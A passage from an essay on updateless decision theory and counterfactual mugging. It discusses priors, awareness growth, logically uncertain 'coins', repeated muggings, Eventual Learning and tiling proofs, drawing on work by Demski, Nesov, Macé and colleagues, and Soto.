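The length of a description also depends on the language. In Solomonoff induction the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. Changing the machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant. This is tolerable for an agent that only predicts, because the choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes before the evidence outweighs the prior. An updateless agent choosing how to treat Omega doesn't let the evidence outweigh the prior in that way. If Omega's description is a few bits shorter than No-mega's in one language, it could be longer in another language that has a short word for No-mega.

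Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents that act can do badly even when they update. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff induction with choosing actions for reward. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives some weight to every computable environment but a great deal to one where departing from the policy leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment looks exactly like the normal one, so the agent never gets evidence against it. In one version, the agent gives hell a weight of about 99% and follows the policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the greatest possible reward from doing so.

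"Refuse Omega" and "pay Omega" are both policies that a computer could follow, so a prior of this kind can make an agent do either. The payer will say that such priors are contrived, and most people would agree, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to single out one machine as the natural one. Giving simpler hypotheses more weight is a good rule, but it leaves some room for argument about which hypotheses are simpler. At Nesov's stakes the payer needs a margin of two bits, and has far more than that if No-mega really takes hundreds of extra bits in any language that a reasonable person would use.

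The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a rule for rewarding refusers has to refer to Omega. Omega's game has a coin, a request, a prediction and a conditional reward. A being might instead reward everyone who never gives money away for nothing, and this rule could be simpler than Omega's.

### Lizard World

Demski describes a place like that in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Suppose the agent's prior gives her an equal chance of ending up in Lizard World or on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They give a great reward to anyone whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory, setting aside how it responds to this incentive.

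The agent finds herself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth L dollars to her, the policy of paying is worth half of $4,950 by her prior, and the policy of refusing is worth half of L. She refuses whenever L is more than $4,950. Even 50 years on Earth without seeing any such lizards would not change her choice, because she values the policies by her prior.

Demski uses the case to expose an assumption behind the claim that updateless agents pay. Even an agent with enough evidence to be confident that she is facing Omega's offer will pay only if nothing else in her prior leads her to refuse. He finds this condition implausible because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she lives in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many crazy worlds. An updateless agent may therefore end up obeying what he calls "random imperatives from imaginary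 Lizards".

One reader asked whether this problem was specific to UDT, since any agent might start with a high prior for a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed that the comparison was important but thought that updateless agents were worse off. An updateful agent drops a hypothesis when the evidence rules it out. She can be stuck with the god of apples, since nothing she sees on Earth counts against him, but she can ignore Lizard World once she knows that she isn't in it. An updateless agent still gives Lizard World its full prior weight after learning the same thing.

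He also considered whether simplicity would help. The lizards might reward behaviour in a great many worlds, so a description of them need not specify Earth or Omega. If the total reward they can give is limited, spreading it over many worlds leaves less for what the agent does on Earth, which would be reassuring. But they might reward only those who refuse muggings in every other world, in which case a single payment to Omega would lose her the entire reward.

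Another reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* again raised the idea of cancelling, arguing that lizards can have a systematic effect only if more worlds reward a given act than punish it, and that there may be as many anti-lizards as lizards. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He now claimed that, unless someone designs the prior to avoid the problem, there will probably be many situations where such worlds influence an updateless agent more than her knowledge of her own branch does.

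A third reader suggested that an agent with limited computing power can ignore the lizards. Many other worlds are more probable than Lizard World and easier to think about, so she does better to spend her effort on those. If the lizards have similar limits, they probably won't spend their effort on her. If they have vastly more computing power, she can't work out what they want, so they have no incentive to try to influence her. This is sensible practical advice, but it is less clear that it favours paying, since before meeting Omega an agent could have given the same reasons for not thinking about Omega.

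Demski showed in the discussion that the same difficulty arises without lizards, in a case about values. A powerful agent can fill the universe with rainbows or with puppies, but is unsure which is valuable. It gives each possibility a probability of one half and will find out before it acts. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if puppies are valuable, because they are harder to make. Making whichever turns out to be valuable is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50. So an updateless agent waits to find out and acts on what it learns.

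Suppose each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the other universe. If rainbows are valuable, they are equally valuable in the universe where the agent finds that puppies are, and vice versa. Making whichever turns out to be valuable is still worth 95 under the prior. But always making rainbows is now worth 100, because in half the cases it earns 100 in each of two universes. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that it lives in the universe where puppies matter. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours", because what happens in one world depends on what the agent does in another. No-mega, the lizards, and Omega on heads are all nosy neighbours.

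Someone who trusts UDT completely will accept all of these verdicts. Demski has an imaginary interlocutor argue that an updateless agent passes up the best act in her own branch only for a good reason, namely a larger gain elsewhere, judged by her prior. If the prior really did give Lizard World a 50% chance, refusing Omega was the right policy, and an agent on Earth has no more cause to regret it than a payer has to regret handing over $100 on tails. Demski replies that a reason based on the prior is not necessarily a good one. People who set up a decision problem assume that the prior describes reality well, but an agent who has to act on a broad and partly foolish prior can't assume that.

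## An agent that had never conceived of the predictor

An agent who gives Omega even one chance in a trillion can still compare paying with refusing and plan for the meeting. Nesov's agent may never have thought of such a being. If so, none of the possible worlds she considers contains Omega, and she has no prior probability to use in planning.

She can't get the missing number by conditionalization, which only moves probability among the possibilities she started with. If she is certain that any stranger who asks her for money is a beggar, a salesman or a swindler, she will stay certain of that whatever she learns.

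Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone comes to consider a possibility she had never conceived of, rather than learning that a known possibility is true. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), count someone as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect in this sense, because it was beyond the science of their day. Someone who knows what a surprise party is can also be unaware of one, if the possibility doesn't occur to her when she is deciding. Nesov's agent may likewise lack the idea of a being that predicts people, or she may know Newcomb's problem well but never have imagined a predictor that tosses coins.

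### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for responding to awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already had in mind, the rule tells her to keep the ratio of their probabilities the same:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B).

Here P stands for her probabilities before her awareness grows, and P⁺ for her probabilities afterwards. Suppose a stranger asks her for money, and she thinks there is a 50% chance he is a beggar, a 30% chance he is a salesman and a 20% chance he is a swindler. If she then thinks of Omega and gives it 1%, the other three fall to 49.5%, 29.7% and 19.8%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give Omega.

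Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can also be wrong about the old possibilities. In one of their examples, your partner has told you she is working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with friendship than it did before, and it isn't irrational to change your mind this way.

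In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. Pettigrew retells one of her cases in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022). You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or his landlord, so you give probability one half to the singer being a tenant. Then you realise that Bob may share the flat with another tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism, "the landlord" must stay as likely as both "Bob" and "a tenant". "Bob" and "a tenant" must then be equally likely, which leaves a probability of zero that the singer is the other tenant you have just thought of.

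A defender of the rule could split these cases into two steps. Awareness first grows in line with the rule, and then a separate act of learning changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing further happens to the person that could explain the second step. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides the process differently. The agent first revises the set of possibilities she considers and then extends her beliefs to cover the revised set. He takes Mahtani's cases to show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

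Steele and Stefánsson doubt that there is any general rule of this conservative kind, since nothing clearly separates the beliefs that a new possibility affects from those it doesn't. Pettigrew reaches a similar view by examining what six arguments for conditionalization would imply about awareness growth. Some place no constraint on the new probabilities, while others place constraints that he finds implausibly strict. He concludes that awareness growth constrains our beliefs much less than new evidence does.

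Part of the trouble is that nobody can plan for a particular case of awareness growth. A patient can decide today what she will believe after each possible test result, but you can't plan how you would respond to the thought of a second tenant without already having that thought. Likewise, an agent who had planned what to do if Omega appeared would already have conceived of it.

Whether paying is the better policy in the mugging depends on how likely Omega is compared with No-mega. Both are new to the agent, so reverse Bayesianism would not tell her how to compare them, even if it is right about old ratios.

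### Was there already room for Omega?

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks orthodox Bayesianism can already describe these cases. Her example is someone who has received a wrapped book, thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. On the orthodox view, this person must also have a credence in a catch-all proposition, that the book is something else. When the person learns about short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", and the other two possibilities stay as they were. De Canson describes awareness growth as an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart.

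Critics of this approach object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a possibility without knowing what it is. De Canson answers that we often can. If the person who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book probably isn't anything as ordinary as a novel or poems. Conversely, someone can know what novels and poems are and have no idea which is the likelier gift. This reply seems right, and most sensible people would admit that there are kinds of strangers they haven't thought of.

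If so, the agent did have an earlier probability that covered Omega, but she could do little with it. Suppose she gave 1% to "a kind of stranger I have never imagined". That 1% covers Omega, No-mega and everything else she had failed to imagine. Before Omega spoke, she could not have divided it among them, or said what any policy would earn her in those cases. De Canson deliberately does not address which norms should govern the new credences.

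De Canson also considers someone who is certain that every book is a novel or a collection of poems, and so has no catch-all to split. She treats this as an instance of an old problem for orthodox Bayesianism, which requires people to recognise every necessary truth and every logical relation between their beliefs. An agent who was certain that strangers are only beggars, salesmen and swindlers would be another instance. The agent made a mistake before she met Omega, but pointing this out doesn't tell her what to do now.

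Mahtani herself suggests that a theory should include people's dispositional attitudes towards propositions they are unaware of. This might give Nesov's agent something closer to an earlier opinion. If she has always been disposed to dismiss strangers with incredible stories, she had a kind of attitude to Omega's speech before she heard it. But few people have a settled disposition about whether beings that reward payers are more common than beings that reward refusers.

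### Reopening a plan

An updateless agent is supposed to keep to her policy, even if she chose it before she thought of something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two ways she might respond to this problem. A closed-minded agent ignores what she has since become aware of and keeps to her policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have had at the outset if she had been aware of everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done.

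Their interest in the question comes from AI. Agents that bargain can gain by committing first, so an early AI system might adopt an updateless policy before it has thought of all the relevant possibilities. For instance, it might not have conceived of an attitude to fairness that the other side holds.

Revising a prior in this way differs from updating it, because the open-minded agent adds possibilities to her original prior and gives them weights, but doesn't rule out the worlds that her observations contradict. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. Alice faces a predictor who moves first, knowing how she will respond, and she sees his move before making her own. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she would dare whatever he did, and dares if he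 foresees that she would give way. A crazy predictor always dares.

Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better when p is above 1/10. If Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, she will plan to always dare and expect any predictor to swerve.

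Now suppose the predictor dares, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that he might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway. If she is open-minded, she asks what p should have been. If she settles on one half, her revised prior gives always daring an expected value of −5 and swerving −1, so she changes her plan and swerves.

If she settles on 5%, she keeps to her plan and crashes, because always daring is worth −0.5 by her revised prior, which is better than −1. An updateful driver who had just watched the predictor dare would swerve to avoid a crash, whatever p had been. An open-minded Alice is still updateless, because she gives weight to the normal predictor who would have swerved, even though she can see that this hasn't happened.

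### The price of an open mind

A normal predictor can take advantage of Alice's willingness to reconsider. If he foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, he can make her think of them by daring, and she gets −1. A closed-minded Alice would have dared, so he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by widening her awareness, and the policy she then prefers does worse against that adversary than her old one. Alice is exploitable whenever p is above 1/10. The only unexploitable policy consistent with her original plan is always to dare, which isn't ex ante optimal under her revised prior.

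They also define a compromise, in which an agent is open-minded except where this would make her exploitable. In Chicken, the compromise has the same result as a closed mind. Macé and colleagues think it gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation, and the numbers support them. Compared with always daring, swerving loses Alice 1 if the predictor is normal and saves her 9 if he is crazy. It is worth accepting when

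9p > 1 − p,

which again means p above 1/10. She is exploitable only when her prior implies that the protection is worth more than it costs.

One reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual formulation of these problems. Macé and colleagues replied that the open-minded agent gives up no expected value by the prior she now thinks she should have had. This answers the objection for an agent who trusts her revised prior. They allow that she might still choose to close her mind, for example if others can simulate a fixed policy more easily and so will take it more seriously, or if she expects further thought to lead her to beliefs she now rejects.

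### Meeting Omega for the first time

Macé and colleagues do not apply their proposal to counterfactual mugging, so what follows is an extension of it.

A closed-minded agent who had never conceived of Omega has no earlier plan to follow when Omega appears. Macé and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent discovers that her plan requires something impossible. They suggest that she might then be open-minded, or follow the policy closest to her old one. If the agent who meets Omega had a policy of never giving strangers money for nothing, the closest policy is presumably to refuse to pay. But her old policy was meant for beggars and swindlers, so it is weak evidence of what she would have planned for Omega.

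An open-minded agent adds Omega to her original prior, with heads and tails equally likely. She keeps heads in that prior even though the coin landed tails. If she gives little enough weight to predictors that reward refusing, paying is the better policy by her revised prior, and she hands over the $100.

This partly explains why an agent might set aside the coin's result but keep her knowledge of the game, a distinction Nesov could find no reason for. She needs the idea of Omega to have any prior about it, but she doesn't need to know how the coin landed. A refuser also can't appeal to an earlier time when the agent would have signed a contract to refuse, since she had not then conceived of either being and would have had no opinion about it.

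However, she may keep only the idea of Omega, not the evidence that she has met it. Once she thinks of No-mega too, she adds it to her revised prior in the same way.

Her decision may therefore depend on how many predictors she has thought of. Macé and colleagues mention, as an unrealistic example, an agent who sets priors by the principle of indifference, giving each possibility equal weight. Suppose an agent divides her weight equally among the predictors she can conceive of, and divides it again whenever she thinks of another. For each list of predictors, the table gives the expected value of each policy, assuming she is sure to meet one of the predictors on the list and every reward is $10,000.

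| Beings she has thought of | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | $4,950 | $0 |
| Omega and No-mega | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| The same, and Yes-mega | $4,983 | $3,333 |
| The same, and one that rewards all who never give money away for nothing | $3,738 | $5,000 |

The agent changes her mind with every new idea, so her answer to Omega depends on the order in which the ideas occur to her. A better rule for setting priors would make her less erratic, but she would still need to have such a rule.

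### Anyone can tell a story

In Chicken, the predictor has to dare in order to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and he crashes if she dares too. Making Omega's speech carries no such risk, so a fraud can repeat it to someone who has never heard of Omega and widen her awareness just as well as a genuine Omega would.

An open-minded agent who pays on hearing the speech is therefore exploitable in Macé and colleagues' sense. If the speaker is a fraud, she loses $100, whereas she would have lost nothing under her old habit of refusing strangers. Keeping that habit would protect her, but as in Chicken, the protection has a drawback, because she would also refuse every genuine Omega.

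The economics paper *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises a related worry about using reverse Bayesianism in games. A player may point out a new possibility for strategic reasons, so the listener could go wrong by simply adding it to her beliefs. In the paper's model, a principal offers contracts to an agent, who can make her aware that his costs might be higher than she had imagined. Once she is aware of these higher costs, the model applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types of agent she can't rule out.

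Nesov's agent can likewise ask who would gain by telling her about Omega. If she does, she will think of frauds, and a sensible revised prior will give them much more weight than it gives Omega. But she has been told only about Omega. If she adds only what she has heard, her prior will include a fair coin, a generous predictor and no frauds, and by that prior paying is worth $4,950. She needs a rule for deciding which unmentioned possibilities to consider, as well as how much weight to give each.

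Macé and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. They suggest that an agent might have principles for assigning a prior to any possibilities she comes to consider, perhaps favouring simple or natural hypotheses, and might revise those principles as she reflects. They expect that fully applying such principles will often take too much computation, and they are not certain that suitable ones exist. An agent could at least adopt the general approach before she meets anyone like Omega, by resolving that if a stranger ever describes a game that is new to her, she will first consider what other possibilities she has missed. She can plan for this because, as Steele and Stefánsson point out, people can expect to think of new things without knowing what they will be, for example when they use a new technology or go to an arts festival.

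## How much knowledge to set aside: repeated muggings and mathematical coins

An open-minded agent who hears of Omega for the first time keeps the idea of Omega and sets aside the result of the toss. With a fair coin, she goes back to even odds, which everyone agrees were correct before the toss. It is harder to say which odds she goes back to if her opinion of the coin had changed many times before Omega arrived, or if the "coin" is a fact of arithmetic that could not have been otherwise. It is also unclear how long she should keep ignoring something she knows.

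### A coin that landed long ago

The payer's calculation holds even if the coin landed years ago and Omega knew the result all along, as long as the odds were even from the agent's point of view.

In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, MBlume replaced the coin with a marble in an urn. If the marble is red, Omega gives 1,000 units of utility to an agent it predicts would pay. If the marble is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 units. One reader wondered whether it mattered that the marble was already in the urn, or that a deterministic process might have put it there. Another replied that a ball already in an urn is as random as a coin toss for anyone who doesn't know the outcome. This seems right, since people bet on the next card from a shuffled pack at the usual odds even though the order of the cards is already fixed.

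The harder part of MBlume's post is about which odds to use. If p is the probability of red, the policy of paying is worth

p × 1,000 − (1 − p) × 1,000 = 2,000p − 1,000.

MBlume imagined that the agent had studied the urn for years and kept changing her estimate. Suppose she gave red a probability of 30% at twenty and 70% at forty. The policy of paying is worth −400 by the earlier estimate and +400 by the later one. Once Omega tells her that the marble is blue, paying is worth −1,000. This difficulty is easy to miss with Nesov's stakes, because any probability of heads above 1 in 101 favours paying.

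One reader thought MBlume's agent should use whatever she believes now. But she now believes that the marble is blue, so she would refuse to pay. Another reader mentioned hindsight bias in legal cases. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions has to judge how likely an accident looked beforehand, even though it knows the accident happened. The comparison is helpful, but the court can go by what was known when the company made its decision, whereas MBlume's agent had no decision to make about the urn until Omega appeared.

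Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, suggest looking at what Omega takes into account when it predicts. In their example, the coin has an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If Omega, on heads, works out what the agent would have done on tails after seeing the same demonstration, then the agent should learn from the demonstration and ignore only the final toss. At Nesov's stakes, she refuses if she has seen 100 tails in a row, because her probability for heads on the next toss is then 1 in 102.

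Now suppose Omega averages over every demonstration she might have seen and, if the coin lands heads, rewards her with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying. Refusing after 100 tails would lower her chance of a reward even in worlds where the demonstration went differently, so she pays no matter what she has seen.

Under UDT, how much knowledge the agent should set aside depends partly on how Omega makes its predictions. If Omega predicts what MBlume's agent would do with everything she had learned before it revealed the marble, she should use her latest estimate. This is a better answer than picking an arbitrary moment from her past, but she still has to know how Omega predicts.

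### When the coin is a digit of pi

In September 2009, Nesov published a sequel to his puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. People are logically uncertain about a fact when it follows from what they already know but they haven't worked it out. In the sequel, Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay on an even digit. Before hearing the digit, most people would consider even and odd equally likely, so the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. As with the coin, Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the result.

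With an ordinary coin, the payer can say that heads was possible. But here the reward depends on the 10,000th digit of pi being odd, which is mathematically impossible. Someone willing to lose $100 because a coin might have landed heads could reasonably refuse to pay in this case.

Nesov thought this reaction rests on a mistake about the word "could", and explained why by describing how Omega predicts. Suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Since 5 is odd, Omega has to find out whether the agent would have paid on an even digit. It can't do this by running her program unchanged, because the program would calculate the digit and find that it's odd. So Omega edits the program, replacing the result of that calculation with "even", and checks whether the edited program pays. Nesov argued that we do much the same when we ask what someone would have done if a coin had landed differently.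 We change one thing she knows and leave the rest alone.

A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and if so, how Omega would work out what would happen if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, because the result depends on how Omega makes the edit. There is an objective answer to what the program would do if *told* that a digit was even, because Omega can just run the program with that message as input. But this avoids the difficulty by replacing the digit with a message, which could have been different.

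Someone replied to this commenter that some facts are harder to edit than others. The 10,000th digit of pi has little to do with anything else the agent knows, while whether small numbers are even affects much of what she calculates.

Dai suggested in the comments that the agent could pay without supposing that arithmetic might have been different. If Omega predicts by running an edited copy of her, then when her calculation gives "even", she can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has edited her, so she doesn't know the digit and should act accordingly. Like the argument that she might be Omega's simulation, this one fails if Omega predicts her by some other method.

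Nesov also suggested treating the position of the digit as random. Omega might have asked about the 10,001st digit instead of the 10,000th, and about half of such questions have an odd answer. The agent's rewards would then be in possible worlds, but she would be paying to do well across many questions when Omega has asked her only one.

### Where the even odds come from

*Another attempt to explain UDT* acknowledges that the original mugging assumes equal weights for the heads and tails universes. Few people would dispute that assumption for a fair coin. For a mathematical fact, however, the weights can only come from a state of ignorance that the agent reconstructs, and she may be able to reconstruct more than one such state.

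Take the number 2 to the power of 65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits and begins with a 2. Suppose Omega asks for $10 because the first digit is even, and would have paid $9 if it had been odd. An agent who gives even and odd equal odds will refuse, because paying loses 50 cents on average. But the first digits of large powers tend to follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common and an even digit has a probability of only 39.11%. By these odds, paying is worth

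0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 = $1.57.

Both calculations set aside knowledge of the first digit, but giving equal odds also sets aside Benford's law. Whoever poses the puzzle has to either say whether the agent should set aside Benford's law or state the weights directly.

It is natural to give even and odd equal odds for the 10,000th digit of pi. But suppose Omega asks about the second decimal digit, which is 4. Almost anyone who has heard of pi knows that it begins 3.14, so there was probably never a time when the agent understood the question, gave even and odd equal odds, and would have signed a contract to pay. She would have to imagine a version of herself without this knowledge and guess what else that version didn't know. The case for paying is weaker here because it relies on the judgement of someone who probably never existed.

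*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts a "stupid" agent with a "smart" one and says that an agent unable to compute the result should agree to pay. An agent able to compute it may still pay if a less capable agent built it. Suppose the less capable agent is building a successor that will meet Omega next year. The builder estimates that a successor that pays is worth $4,950 and one that refuses is worth nothing, so it will build one that pays even after computing the digit.

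*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an extreme consequence of this reasoning. If an AI bets on digits of pi the way it bets on coins, consistency seems to require it to keep the same "logical prior" forever. It would then keep paying Omega even after the digit became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post asks whether this conclusion can be avoided. One commenter thought the game isn't well defined when the coin is mathematical.

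An agent also has a practical reason not to trust its early opinions about mathematics. Logical induction lets a program assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them as it computes. Its first probabilities can be almost anything, because the program has had no time to improve them. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible", and say that an agent using it to choose commitments would be choosing more or less arbitrarily. They would like the agent to treat what it learns by calculation like the demonstration tosses, and act on it wherever that is an advantage. They have not yet shown how to make an agent do this, but they have proposed what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

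### Paying every week for one toss

Even with an ordinary coin, an agent can end up ignoring the result for a very long time. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega comes back a week after the first payment to ask for another $100 because of the same toss, and keeps doing so every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that she would have paid on tails.

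By her prior, each week's payment is part of a gamble worth $4,950. Demski assumes that utility rises in proportion to money and that later weeks count for less, so that the total is finite. If each week counts for d times as much as the week before, always paying is worth

$4,950 × (1 + d + d² + …) = $4,950 ÷ (1 − d).

If d is 0.999, this is $4.95 million. Failing to pay in any week lowers the total, and nothing the agent observes will change the prior she uses to calculate it. An agent following classic UDT therefore pays every week forever.

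Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish giving up so much money for a world that never existed. Anyone who would still pay happily can consider the same game with a digit of pi in place of the coin.

After 50 years, the agent will have paid Omega $260,000, but she would have received $26 million if the coin had landed heads. One reader pointed out that the game resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, which seems right. If it was wise to agree to the whole series before the toss, an agent who wants to stop paying in week 100 needs a reason she didn't have in week 1. Demski later admitted that the example mostly persuades people who already share his unease.

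A review of the essay suggests that an agent keep its prior about physics but update its beliefs about logic. Such an agent would still pay when the problem uses a coin toss, but not when it uses a digit of pi. This rule is simple and fits the common intuition that a coin could have landed differently but a digit of pi couldn't have been different. However, the agent's builder would still have reason to want a successor that pays in both cases.

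### Eventual Learning and Learning-UDT

Demski's larger worry is that an updateless agent may never recover from a foolish prior, such as a belief in the imaginary lizards who reward people for refusing Omega. He defines two conditions under which an agent would learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ be that prior updated on the first n observations.

Under *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time t follows UDT, but uses P_f(t) as its prior. Here f(t) is the number of observations the agent has taken into account. It can lag behind t, but has to grow without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every fact.

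Suppose an agent updates on each observation a year after making it. In the weekly mugging, she pays 52 times and then stops, because she now gives heads a probability of zero. By her original prior, and ignoring the discount for later weeks, this is worth 52 × $4,950, or $257,400. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, she would keep paying whenever it landed tails, because she would not yet have updated on the latest toss. Eventual Learning also allows an agent to update at once, but Demski has slower updating in mind, because he wants an agent that faces a new toss each week to learn to pay.

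*Learning-UDT* requires that, for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, the agent's original prior, so the agent still has to follow that prior except in some early decisions. The condition can hold only if P₀, P₁, P₂ and the rest eventually recommend the same acts.

In the weekly mugging, the agent should pay every week by P₀, but once she has updated on tails she should refuse every week, so nothing she does can satisfy Learning-UDT. An agent can be sure of satisfying it only if her prior limits how much one branch can depend on what she does in another. Demski imagines a critic objecting that he is advising people to be deluded unless the real world has the same limits. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that the world doesn't have them, but he compares the restriction to a common assumption in research on learning.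 An agent can't safely learn by exploring if any step might kill it, so researchers often assume that there are no such traps.

Demski uses Eventual Learning to question the usual claim that UDT solves counterfactual mugging, though he doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a true requirement of rationality. A realistic agent has to learn which problem it faces, and UDT doesn't guarantee that it will act on what it learns. He concludes that the solution is "somewhat imaginary". This is a strong argument against the claim that UDT would make a real agent pay, but it leaves open whether an agent with the right prior should.

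### Would an agent that learns rewrite itself?

The obvious objection to Eventual Learning is that the agent will not want to keep it. An agent that updates after a year can foresee in week 1 that she will stop paying in week 53. By her week 1 prior, she will then give up a gamble worth $4,950 every week, so she would rewrite herself to keep paying if she could. Yudkowsky's argument against refusers also applies to her refusals after the first year.

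Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved UDT free of the same problem. He also thought that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance.

A year later, Demski and colleagues published proofs that, under certain assumptions, UDT agents do not prefer to rewrite themselves. Researchers say a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no wish to change it. One proof concerns agents that choose a whole policy at once. For any policy that involves rewriting, another produces the same behaviour without it. If the agent's utility depends only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so rewriting is never strictly better.

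They were not satisfied with this result, because a realistic agent can't work out its response to everything in one enormous calculation. Dai's first version of UDT chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press either a green or a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It wins $10 for pressing green both times and $5 for pressing red both times. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red too.

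Demski and colleagues prove that even this kind of agent has no reason to rewrite itself if it avoids such failures and can change only one response with each rewrite. They must also assume that the agent can judge how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call the assumption "rather strong". *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken this assumption for agents that learn, allowing an error whose average shrinks to zero over time.

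These proofs partly support the objection, because they describe agents that would stay updateless, while an agent that learns might change itself. But they evaluate every option using the agent's own prior. If that prior is foolish, the agent's preference for staying as it is gives us little reason to favor its design.

Demski's essay includes an example in which even a firm believer in UDT would want an agent to learn. Suppose we are building an AI and want it to use our own prior, but we have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. Using the wrong one would be catastrophic, and the AI will be able to find out which is right. We would surely want it to do so and then use the right one, rather than give both equal weight forever. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since none of us knows exactly which prior we ought to have.

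### Giving up some information

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, argued in 2024 that learning any fact involves the same trade-off. An agent who learns a fact can use it to make better decisions, but if she always acts on it, she loses whatever she could have gained by committing herself before she learned it.

Take the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose that knowing it would be worth V dollars to the agent elsewhere, that there is a probability m that Omega will mug her over it, and that she will refuse to pay once she knows it is even. Learning the digit is better when

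V > $4,950 × m.

If m is one in a million, the digit only has to be worth half a cent, so she should usually learn it. If she needed it only for a quiz show, she could work it out, answer, and then forget it.

Soto thinks the trade-off is common when agents interact. In Chicken, for example, a driver who commits herself before looking may frighten the other into swerving, but if both do this, they crash.

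Soto argues that an agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and only then deciding which facts to use. If this decision depends on everything she has learned, other agents can exploit that dependence as before, and if it doesn't, she has still committed herself in ignorance. An agent can be partly updateless in many ways between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and he sees no simple rule for choosing among them. He was responding to people who expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid conflict by being updateless, and he thought it unlikely that most such systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

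Demski has explored a different kind of compromise, modeled on bargaining between the heads and tails branches. In a simple version, Omega will visit five times and the agent starts with $500. She pays the number of times that maximizes the product of her final wealth on heads and her final wealth on tails. This is the economist John Nash's rule for dividing the gains from a bargain, assuming each side would have nothing if they failed to agree.

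| Times she pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then stops, without ever updating on the coin. This fits the intuition that a few payments are reasonable but endless payments are not. But it assumes that the version of her who sees tails would have nothing without a deal. If that version would otherwise keep her $500, she gains nothing from any of these deals.

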